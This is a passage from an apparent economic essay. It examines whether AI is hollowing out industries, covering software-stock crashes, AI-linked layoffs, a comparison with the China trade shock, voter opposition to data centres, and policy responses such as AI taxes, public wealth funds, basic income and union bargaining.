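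But cash flow from operations fell 29%, and the company forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter. The shares dropped sharply on that forecast (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). The slowdown could be an early stage of hollowing out, or it could be what happens to any software company that already has most of the large customers it can get.

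Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Some of the support staff who were cut moved to other jobs in the company. Salesforce has kept its customers and widened its margin while needing far fewer people in that department, much like the law partners in the example.

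The analysts who call the crash an overreaction may also be judging too soon. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be open and AI coding might become a bigger threat to software companies.

### When a provider enters its customers' markets

Anthropic helped set off the crash. At the end of January it released tools for legal, sales and marketing work, and Herbert reported that the selling sped up afterwards. Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal databases, each lost more than a tenth of their market value on 3 February.

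Investors had already reacted to less than that. In the autumn of 2025, shares in DocuSign, which sells software for signing and managing contracts, fell by about 12% after OpenAI described a contract tool it had built for its own staff and wasn't selling. In February 2026, CrowdStrike's shares fell about 8% in a day after Anthropic announced a product that searches programs for security flaws.

Investors who react this way can badly misjudge a business, as they did with CrowdStrike. Better AI also gave attackers better tools, so companies spent more on defence. Jonathan Ho of William Blair told MarketWatch that investors had gone from seeing security companies as threatened by AI to seeing them as a "critical requirement for AI adoption" (*Salesforce earnings will give a status check*, 2026).

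Coding is the market where AI providers have clearly taken business from established companies. GitHub Copilot lost most of its market share, and Cursor had to train its own models to stop relying on a supplier that had become a competitor. Copilot's revenue still doubled because the market grew so fast. Elsewhere, providers have also worked with the companies they might replace. Jose lists partnerships with AI laboratories among the reasons software stocks recovered. A provider that wants to reach hospitals quickly may do better selling through a company that already has contracts with them.

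Chegg is a much clearer example of a company hurt by AI. It sold homework help to students by subscription, and in May 2023 its shares lost almost half their value in a day after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $77.7 million, 43% lower than a year earlier, and that October it cut 45% of its staff. Chegg also blamed Google, whose AI summaries answered students' questions before the students reached Chegg's site.

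Chegg's product was mostly correct answers to standard questions, which a general model could soon supply for little or nothing without Chegg's private records. Students still get at least as much homework help as before, so Chegg's decline is hollowing out in the strict sense, though of one company and its closest competitors. Nadella warned in July, as Nolan reported, that customers are giving the laboratories the ability to compete with them one day. Chegg's case suggests that a company whose knowledge is already in textbooks can lose its business without giving the laboratories anything.

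### IBM and the IT services companies

On 14 July 2026, IBM, which sells mainframe computers, software and consulting, had its worst day on the stock market since at least 1968. Its shares fell 25%, which wiped out nearly $70 billion of market value, according to The Free Press Journal. The company had announced second-quarter revenue of about $17.2 billion, up 1% from a year earlier, but investors had expected growth of about 5%.

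In *Why IBM just suffered its worst stock crash of all time*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that some commentators took the crash as proof that the SaaSpocalypse was real after all. Goldman Sachs warned that investors would see IBM's results as confirming the case against software companies, while Bank of America still recommended IBM's shares.

IBM gave a different explanation. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that in the last weeks of June clients had moved money to servers, storage and memory because they expected prices for this scarce hardware to rise. Several large deals also failed to close on time. Axios' *This "will rattle many"* (2026) reported that analysts expected software revenue to grow by 5% rather than 10%, and infrastructure revenue, which includes mainframes, to fall by 7% rather than 3%.

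If Krishna is right, AI hurt IBM by using up its customers' budgets. A bank with a $100 million technology budget that suddenly has to pay $15 million more for memory and servers may put off buying a new mainframe, even if no AI can do the mainframe's job. Investors saw a different danger in February, when IBM's shares fell 13% in a day after Anthropic said its coding agent could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many mainframes still use. Delayed sales may come back, but a chief executive has good reason to describe lost sales as delayed, and one quarter isn't enough to tell which these are.

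Companies that sell the labour of programmers and consultants should be more exposed, because they charge for the kind of work that AI agents now do. Accenture, one of the largest, increased its revenue by 7% to $69.7 billion in the year to August 2025, and Jose says its strong results helped lift the sector in 2026. Accenture also said in 2025 that it was laying off people it couldn't retrain for AI work. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, though its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason.

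### Law firms and call centres

Law firms are mostly private partnerships, so they have no share price to watch. The 100 highest-earning American firms increased their combined revenue by about 13% in 2024, to some $158 billion, according to the magazine *The American Lawyer*. That was before the most capable legal tools came out, so the growth is little guide to how firms will cope with them.

Many firms still charge by the hour, so they lose revenue when AI speeds up their work. A firm that bills $600 an hour for a ten-hour review earns $6,000. If AI cuts the review to two hours and the rate stays the same, the firm earns $1,200. It can limit the loss by charging a fixed fee of, say, $4,000. The client then saves $2,000, and the firm earns more per hour worked. But a client with its own AI may soon ask why two hours of work costs $4,000. Margins could therefore rise for a few years before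 they fall, so good results now don't rule out a later decline.

Customer support has the longest record of AI's effect on an industry. Shares in Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres for other businesses, lost more than 80% of their value between the start of 2022 and the end of 2025. Its revenue rose from €7.1 billion in 2021 to €10.3 billion in 2024, partly because it bought a competitor. Investors evidently expected much worse results than the company had yet reported.

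The Swedish payments company Klarna shows why the change has been uneven. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support agents. Its chief executive admitted in 2025 that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Even so, Goldman's economists now see AI reducing employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs.

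Large companies as a whole are not losing profits to the technology giants. MarketWatch cited FactSet data that put third-quarter earnings growth at 27% for the seven largest American technology companies and 34.7% for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. The 493 include makers of memory chips, which AI has made very profitable, so the figure overstates growth at ordinary businesses. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies in every sector are already losing their profits to a few AI companies.

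### Counting the lost jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, attributes layoffs to AI only when a company announces them and names AI as the reason. Its count leaves out jobs that disappear when a bank stops hiring analysts or an agency doesn't replace a designer who leaves. The count could also be too high, since a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. It varies widely by month, with 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

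Goldman also tried to estimate job losses that companies don't announce. In June it used a model to infer from employment patterns a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. Its economists said the true figure for the whole economy was probably smaller, according to Fortune (2026), because the model leaves out much of the hiring that AI creates. Some of that hiring is in construction. Employment in building trades exposed to data centres is 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished and few laid-off designers will take them.

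Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find a new job, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year later. The delay was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

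Young people have more trouble getting a first job. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no similar gap. Companies seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Other changes in those occupations, such as technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic, could explain part of the gap.

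This is the best evidence so far that industries are losing skills, and the loss won't show in their profits for years. An insurer that stops hiring junior adjusters saves money at once and still has its experts. The shortage begins when those experts retire. AI may do the job well enough by then. If it doesn't, and it takes ten years to learn to recognise an inflated repair bill, the insurer can't train replacements quickly or hire them from competitors that also stopped hiring juniors.

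### Why the effects may be slow

AI agents can already finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so these effects on jobs may seem small. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think we should expect this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI a transformative technology but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at length a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

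The economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how American factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. An insurer adopting AI agents has to reorganise in a similar way, by deciding who is responsible for a wrong settlement, satisfying its regulator and changing what its adjusters do.

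American businesses are adopting AI quickly by comparison. In the Census Bureau's survey, 25% of workplaces use it, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. But the survey counts a workplace as a user if it uses AI for anything at all, even writing emails, which changes very little.

The argument is convincing about established companies but weaker about new ones, which have no old organisation to rebuild and can take incumbents' customers while the incumbents are still deciding how to respond. The delay may also end suddenly. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but expects many of the layoffs to come in a recession, when companies have tended to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If so, several years with few layoffs would be poor evidence about the years after.

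### Does GDP look fine?

In a passage quoted by The American Bazaar, Nadella wrote that the "GDP numbers looked fine on the surface" during globalisation, but that the displacement was real and people still feel its consequences.

AI contributes less to American GDP than the spending suggests. Goldman estimates that annual AI hardware investment is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP.

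Much of that hardware comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $80 million of that is for imported servers, the project directly adds only $20 million to GDP. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explained that this makes the boom look smaller in the growth figures than in companies' budgets.

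Such numbers are easy to misread. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only 4% of the economy. But according to Fortune (2025), he warned that growth wouldn't have been close to zero without that investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more.

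These estimates mostly reflect the construction of data centres, not what happens to the businesses that use them, so none of them measures hollowing out. National totals couldn't show it anyway, because they can rise while particular industries or towns decline, as happened with trade.

### What the China shock did

The best evidence on whether globalisation hollowed out American industries comes from studies by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. American imports from China grew very fast after 1990, especially once China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *The China Syndrome* (2013) examined how this affected the places that made the same goods.

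They divided the mainland United States into 722 *commuting zones*, areas within which most people both live and work. They then calculated how exposed each zone was to Chinese imports, based on which industries it had at the start. Suppose imports of Chinese furniture rise by $5 billion and the country has 500,000 furniture workers, an increase of $10,000 per furniture worker. A zone with 10,000 workers has an exposure of $2,000 per worker if 2,000 of them work in furniture, and $100 per worker if 100 do.

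A simple comparison of the two zones could mislead, because Americans might be buying more Chinese furniture for domestic reasons, such as a housing boom. So the economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase in US imports that came from China's growing ability to produce.

They found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. The difference between the two furniture zones would be a little over one point. In exposed places, unemployment rose, wages outside manufacturing fell, and more people claimed disability benefits. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, or about 1.5 million jobs.

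*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), which Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, also counts the losses at suppliers and local businesses. It estimates that 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs were lost in total between 1999 and 2011.

Most people did not move away or find other work within a few years, though economists had expected them to. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the growth in import competition had levelled off around 2010, but that employment rates and incomes in the exposed places were still lower in 2019. Their later study with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, *Places versus People* (2025), found that total employment eventually recovered in many of these places. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care and retail, often at lower pay, and went largely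 to young people and immigrants who had never worked in manufacturing, so the people who had lost their jobs recovered less well than the places did.

Comparisons between places can't show trade's effect on the whole country, because they miss any benefit that reaches every place equally. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro tried to include such benefits with a model of the whole economy in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019). They attributed about 550,000 lost manufacturing jobs to trade with China between 2000 and 2007 and found that the United States gained slightly overall. Economists still disagree about the national total, but much less about the harm to the most exposed places.

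### How far the comparison holds

AI could easily repeat the basic pattern, in which many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. In the earlier example of ten insurers, competition between model sellers saved policyholders $80 million a year. With four million policyholders, that is $20 each, which few would notice. The adjusters who used to do the work would lose their whole income.

The pace of job losses from AI is also closer to that of the China shock than it seems. The 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs lost to the China shock over 12 years come to 14,000 to 17,000 a month, while Goldman's June estimate for AI was 11,000 a month. The methods are too different for a close comparison, but the China shock would also have looked minor in a monthly report on the whole American labour market. It did so much damage because the losses fell on the same places for years. Small national figures for AI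 are therefore weaker evidence against Nadella's warning than they first appear.

It is much less clear whether AI's losses will be as concentrated. A furniture town often depended on one industry, so when the factory closed, the shops and restaurants lost their customers too. Programmers, lawyers and marketing staff mostly live in large cities with many kinds of employers. They also tend to have more education, which helped workers in earlier waves of technological change. In Goldman's data going back to 1979, displaced workers who were young, college-educated or urban lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as others. Mei thinks it is too early to say how AI's effects differ by place or education.

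The places most like the furniture towns may be outside the United States. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines, and India's technology industry employs more than 5 million. Many of these jobs moved there from rich countries in an earlier round of outsourcing. If AI agents take over support calls and routine programming, many of the job losses will be in Manila and Bengaluru, while the companies saving money will be in New York or London.

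AI could also spread faster than Chinese imports did, because a factory takes years to build and a new model reaches customers everywhere on the day of its release. Kapoor and his co-authors argue that the way companies organise their work slows AI's spread. Imports hit industries one after another as China learned to make more things, so a textile worker who lost their job could look for one in an industry China hadn't reached yet. General-purpose models, however, improve at accounting, design and programming at once, so an accountant may find that the obvious alternatives are shrinking too.

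The comparison is weakest on who loses. Nadella describes the victims as companies that find their knowledge "commoditized right out from underneath them", as quoted by ANI. Some owners did lose from Chinese competition. *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?* (2019), by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager, found that trade with China lowered American consumer prices mainly by forcing domestic producers to accept smaller markups. It estimated the benefit to consumers at about $400,000 per displaced job. An American furniture maker competing with Chinese imports was in much the same position as the insurer whose best adjusters no longer set it apart.

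But Nadella blames outsourcing, and outsourcing usually doesn't harm the companies that do it. Apple and Nike use contractors in Asia to make their products and employ few factory workers at home. They have earned enormous profits, though their success didn't help the Americans who used to make shoes and electronics. Both companies kept their designs, brands and customers, which Nadella wants every company to protect.

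A company can follow Nadella's advice and still eliminate its workers' jobs, as outsourcing did. An insurer could train an agent on its adjusters' corrections, keep the agent to itself and then close most of its claims department. It would have lost nothing to a model provider, but the adjusters would be no better off than if OpenAI had taken the work.

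## Would voters tolerate it, and how could the gains be shared?

Nadella claims that the public won't put up with an AI economy that hollows out industries. An insurer that closes its claims department may keep all its knowledge, but the adjusters who lose their jobs can still vote. A week after his essay, Nadella repeated the claim to the *Wall Street Journal*, predicting that people wouldn't tolerate a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". He criticised executives who see AI as a way to cut costs by cutting jobs, and said they should think about reorganising the jobs instead. He admitted that this would still involve a lot of displacement, but said "there is a path". The path is for companies to build token capital alongside human capital, following a recipe that AI companies ought to provide.

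IANS's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns against AI concentration* (2026) reported that he also said a better message wouldn't be enough and the industry had to earn its "social permission". The idea resembles the "social licence to operate", a phrase mining executives took up in the late 1990s because local protests could stop a mine that had every legal permit. Nadella had made a similar argument about electricity at Davos in January 2026, when he said the industry would lose permission to turn scarce energy into tokens unless the tokens improved things like health and education.

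### A forecast and a moral judgment

"No societal permission" can be a forecast that the public will stop a few companies from hollowing out industries, or a judgment that hollowing them out would be wrong. Either could be true without the other. Nadella's own comparison to outsourcing counts against the forecast. By his account, outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies, so voters and governments must have tolerated it long enough for that to happen.

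The moral judgment is easier to defend for people than for companies. An insurer has no right to keep its customers if a competitor offers the same cover for less, and those customers would be worse off if they stayed. An adjuster who spent 20 years learning the job, and whose corrections trained the system that replaced them, has a better claim to some of the gain. The essay's moral appeal is mainly on behalf of industries, which leaves open how much of the gain a company owes its staff.

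### How trade losses changed votes

The research on trade with China is the best guide to how voters react when an industry shrinks. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared voting in parts of America with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. The more exposed places moved towards Republican candidates for president between 2000 and 2016. In elections to Congress they moved away from the centre. Mostly white districts tended to choose more conservative Republicans, while districts with large minority populations tended to choose more liberal Democrats.

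In a separate note, the four economists estimated that if imports from China had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many other things could also have changed the result. Still, the economic loss from those imports may have decided the election even though it barely showed in national output.

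Voters don't always blame the same party. *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (2022), by Yi Che and colleagues, found that the counties most exposed to Chinese imports moved towards Democrats in congressional elections in the early 2000s, when Democrats in Congress were more likely to vote for limits on trade. Voters also sometimes choose a target that has little to do with their loss. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018) that support for leaving the European Union was higher in British regions that faced more competition from Chinese imports, though leaving did nothing to reduce those imports.

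The response was also slow. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the United States didn't impose large tariffs on its goods until 2018. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck, found no increase in employment in the industries the tariffs protected, while foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Yet people in the protected places became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. So a politician can win votes from people who have lost out without helping them much.

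This supports a weaker forecast than Nadella's. If AI hollows out an industry, its former workers may well change an election, but perhaps 15 years later, by voting against whomever or whatever a politician blames, and without getting their jobs back. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggested watching whether a politician who makes AI a central issue comes to dominate either party, as Trump did with trade.

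### What Americans voted on in 2026

Opposition to AI has come sooner than opposition to Chinese imports did, though so far much of it is directed at data centres. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limiting them in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures to limit data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 to help or endorse them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review process for large developments.

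Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the ballot measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters opposed data centres. People usually start initiatives where opposition is already strong, so these towns may not represent the country. But in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cited an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

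The national result is harder to read as a verdict on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress and at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, their first majority of chambers since before the 2010 elections. But the AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided many races beyond some local ones and the ballot measures. Neither party was widely trusted on AI, either. In a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

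### Profits, or jobs and bills?

In the same poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The environment and economic growth also ranked high, ahead of innovation and competition with China. The published results included no priority about how AI profits are divided, so the poll can't show how many people care about that.

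Other polls suggest Americans do expect an unequal result. In a YouGov survey described in TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*, people expected high earners and technology giants to benefit while low-paid workers were at risk. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

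But people who expect technology giants to get rich may still be angrier about electricity. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Asked about a new data centre in their area, 37% supported it and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

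Nadella is probably right that the industry has a problem with public consent, but the evidence doesn't show that concentrated profits are the main cause. His remedy may therefore not solve it, because thousands of companies training and running their own AI would need data centres too. A family whose electricity bill goes up has little reason to care how many companies' models the nearby data centre runs.

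Local bans on data centers could make the market more concentrated. They don't stop construction nationally, but they can make computing capacity scarcer. That hurts a new competitor still looking for capacity more than a provider that reserved it years ahead.

### From a company's profit to its workers' pay

Nadella wants many companies to own AI, so that the gains don't all go to a few providers. But spreading profits across more companies doesn't mean many more people share them. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold. If $1 billion of profit moves from a model provider to a hundred insurers, much of it stays with the same families, because they own shares in both. Customers may gain if the insurers then compete on price, and people with pensions may gain too, but an insurance adjuster gains only if the employer raises pay.

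Employers share some of their success with workers. In *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (2018), David Card and colleagues reviewed many studies and found that when one company's output per worker is 10% higher than another's, its wages are typically 0.5% to 1.5% higher. If AI raised an insurer's output per worker by 20%, an adjuster earning $60,000 could expect an extra $600 to $1,800 a year.

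*Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline and colleagues, found more sharing. It compared American companies whose patent applications were initially allowed with similar companies whose applications were initially rejected. When a patent was valuable, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar it brought in. The share was about twice as high for people who had worked there since the company applied, while starting pay for new staff didn't rise. Most of the gain went to men and to the better-paid half of the staff. The economists concluded that companies share with senior workers because they are costly to replace.

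Nadella's learning loop may weaken that reason, because an AI system trained on senior adjusters' corrections makes them cheaper to replace. The adjusters who remain may produce more but have less power to ask for a raise. Nadella could reply that having many successful companies gives workers more employers to choose from, which is true as long as those companies still need adjusters.

### What the economists asked for

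On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence warning, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories. The signatories said AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. They asked economists, governments and technology leaders to study the economics and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

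The statement doesn't name a single policy, which helps explain why Jack Clark of Anthropic and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, signed it (Nusca, *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement*, 2026). John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the statement, answered that AI needs steering because the effort to build artificial general intelligence is in practice a plan to displace people from meaningful work (both views in Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

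Cochrane's objection is strong against a government that tries to choose which AI products companies should build, because it would have to predict which ones will help workers. The objection is weaker against help that starts only when people lose their jobs, because that requires no prediction. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but might have only a few years to adapt to AI, so waiting for certainty would mean acting too late.

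Even targeted help needs a way to decide who qualifies. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok compared five measures of how exposed each job is to AI. He found that they differ most on the jobs people most want to flag as at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. A programme for "AI-exposed" workers could therefore include a tax preparer under one measure and exclude the same person under another.

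### Making suppliers easier to leave

Competition law and rules on switching providers mainly protect companies that buy AI. A court can stop a dominant seller from using one product to force another on its customers. In September 2025, for example, the judge in the US search case against Google barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app.

Switching rules make it cheaper to leave any supplier, dominant or not. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to let customers move their data and applications elsewhere. Suppliers can't require more than two months' notice, the move should normally take no more than 30 days after that, and from January 2027 the old supplier can't charge for it. If leaving cost the insurer in the earlier example $1 million instead of $3 million, its supplier could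 overcharge it by only about $200,000 a year over five years instead of $600,000.

The Act doesn't require suppliers to hand over anything protected as their own intellectual property or trade secrets, which is an important gap for Nadella's purposes. A customer should be able to take its claims and corrections, but a supplier could argue that the customer has no right to export the tuned weights of the supplier's model. A rule that settled this in the customer's favour would make Nadella's company veteran test much easier to pass.

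Even the ability to switch AI providers freely wouldn't help an insurer whose best adjusters no longer set it apart, because its rivals would get cheaper AI too. Easy switching could also speed up the loss of adjusters' jobs. Competition policy addresses how much value AI companies capture, so a government that cares about the workers needs other policies as well.

### Taxing profits or tokens

The main case for new taxes is that AI could reduce government revenue as well as workers' pay. Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls bring in about four-fifths of American federal revenue. A childless insurance adjuster earning $60,000 generates roughly $14,000 a year in federal tax, including the employer's share of payroll tax. If an AI system that costs $10,000 replaces the adjuster, the insurer saves about $55,000, and the 21% tax on company profits brings in about $11,500. But if competition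 makes the insurer pass the saving on to policyholders, its profit doesn't rise and the government collects almost no tax on the saving.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a tax on AI use, with perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model going to the government to redistribute. Anthropic later included taxes on computing or tokens in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of ideas for governments, not all of which it endorsed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that the very rich should support a well-designed tax because they would otherwise get a badly designed one. His argument is close to Nadella's about permission, but it leads to a different remedy.

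A 3% tax would have raised about $1.7 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first nine months of 2026, or about $6 for each American adult. Hospitals and small businesses would bear part of the tax through higher prices. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid it unless the government taxed computing too. A tax on profits wouldn't have these problems, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still reporting operating losses, so for now it would raise far more from Nvidia.

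In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo proposed a different change, which was to tax labour and capital more equally. They estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. If an adjuster costs $70,000 a year before tax and an AI system that does the same work costs $78,000, those taxes raise the cost of the adjuster to $87,500 and the system to $81,900. The insurer then replaces the adjuster, even though the adjuster was cheaper before tax. More equal tax rates would prevent that, but they wouldn't save the adjuster's job if the system cost $10,000.

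### Giving the public shares

A public wealth fund would own part of the AI companies on behalf of everyone, so the country would gain even if a few providers captured most of the value. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed such a fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed, who ran in Michigan's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, also want public ownership.

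The fund transfers wealth to the public only if it receives shares for less than they are worth. If the government buys $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the market price, it has exchanged public money for something of equal value, and the public gains only if the shares do better than investors expect. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* described a way to get shares without buying them, a yearly tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would pay shares worth $37.5 billion, or about $140 per American adult. Altman's plan also covered other large companies and privately held land, so the total would be much higher.

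The most serious objection to a public fund is that a government with a large stake in AI companies has a reason to protect their profits. If a regulator forced prices down, the fund's dividend would shrink, and voters who had come to rely on it might object, so the fund could weaken the competition that Nadella and his critics both want. Having an independent manager hold a small stake in every large company would reduce this problem, but the public would receive a smaller share of any profits AI companies make.

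### Paying people directly

A *universal basic income* is a regular payment to every adult, whether or not they work. Nobody has to prove why they lost a job to receive it, so it helps even people whose job losses official measures wouldn't attribute to AI. Nadella told Stratechery that he has "an issue" with it because he wants people and communities to have control and agency, and wants people to have real dignity in their work.

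The evidence gives this objection only limited support. In an American trial that Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the larger payment reduced the share of people in work by about two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Money can also give people more agency, because savings let them turn down a bad job or take time to train for a better one. But the trial can't show what happens to people's sense of purpose in a town where most of the jobs have gone, which is closer to Nadella's worry.

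Cost is the stronger objection. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects in taxes. A smaller payment is affordable but doesn't replace a salary. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the 2025 payment was $1,000.

Help for people who lose their jobs costs far less. Anthropic's list includes an AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme that paid for training and income support when imports cost people their jobs. Benjamin Hyman estimated in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) that workers who got this help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who didn't. But the programme reached few of the people hurt by Chinese competition, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.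 Officials running an AI version would also have to decide which job losses AI caused, which is harder than with imports because AI agents aren't counted at the border as goods are.

Ben Thompson suggested a narrower payment in the Stratechery interview, asking why Microsoft didn't just pay a dividend to people living near its data centres. Nadella said he was open to all ideas. In a county with 50,000 households, paying each one $50 a month would cost $30 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a large data centre. A dividend could win the local permission that the November votes denied, but it wouldn't help an adjuster living 500 miles away.

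### Bargaining over the machine

Workers who can negotiate before the AI system arrives don't have to wait for the government to collect and redistribute the gain. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that bars studios from treating AI-written text as source material or forcing writers to use AI. Actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies studios make of them. Adjusters could ask for something similar, such as a fee when their employer trains a system on their corrections, or a guaranteed share of the resulting savings. That would answer Downes's objection that Nadella wants companies to take from their staff what he doesn't want providers to take from companies.

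The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, made bargaining over AI a central demand in its October 2025 *Workers First* programme. In 2023, Microsoft and the federation agreed to share information about AI, and Microsoft offered to stay neutral if more of its workers wanted to form unions. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. A union contract also mostly helps people who stay in their jobs, and does very little for beginners who are never hired.

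Sanders and his Senate staff went further in an October 2025 report on AI and jobs, calling for large companies to give workers at least 20% of their shares and the right to elect at least 45% of their directors. Shares would give workers part of the profit even if AI weakened their bargaining power, although an adjuster whose savings and salary depend on the same insurer could lose both at once. Board seats may do less for pay than supporters hope. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, found that German companies invested more when they had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but it found little or no effect on wages.

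### Countries that buy their AI abroad

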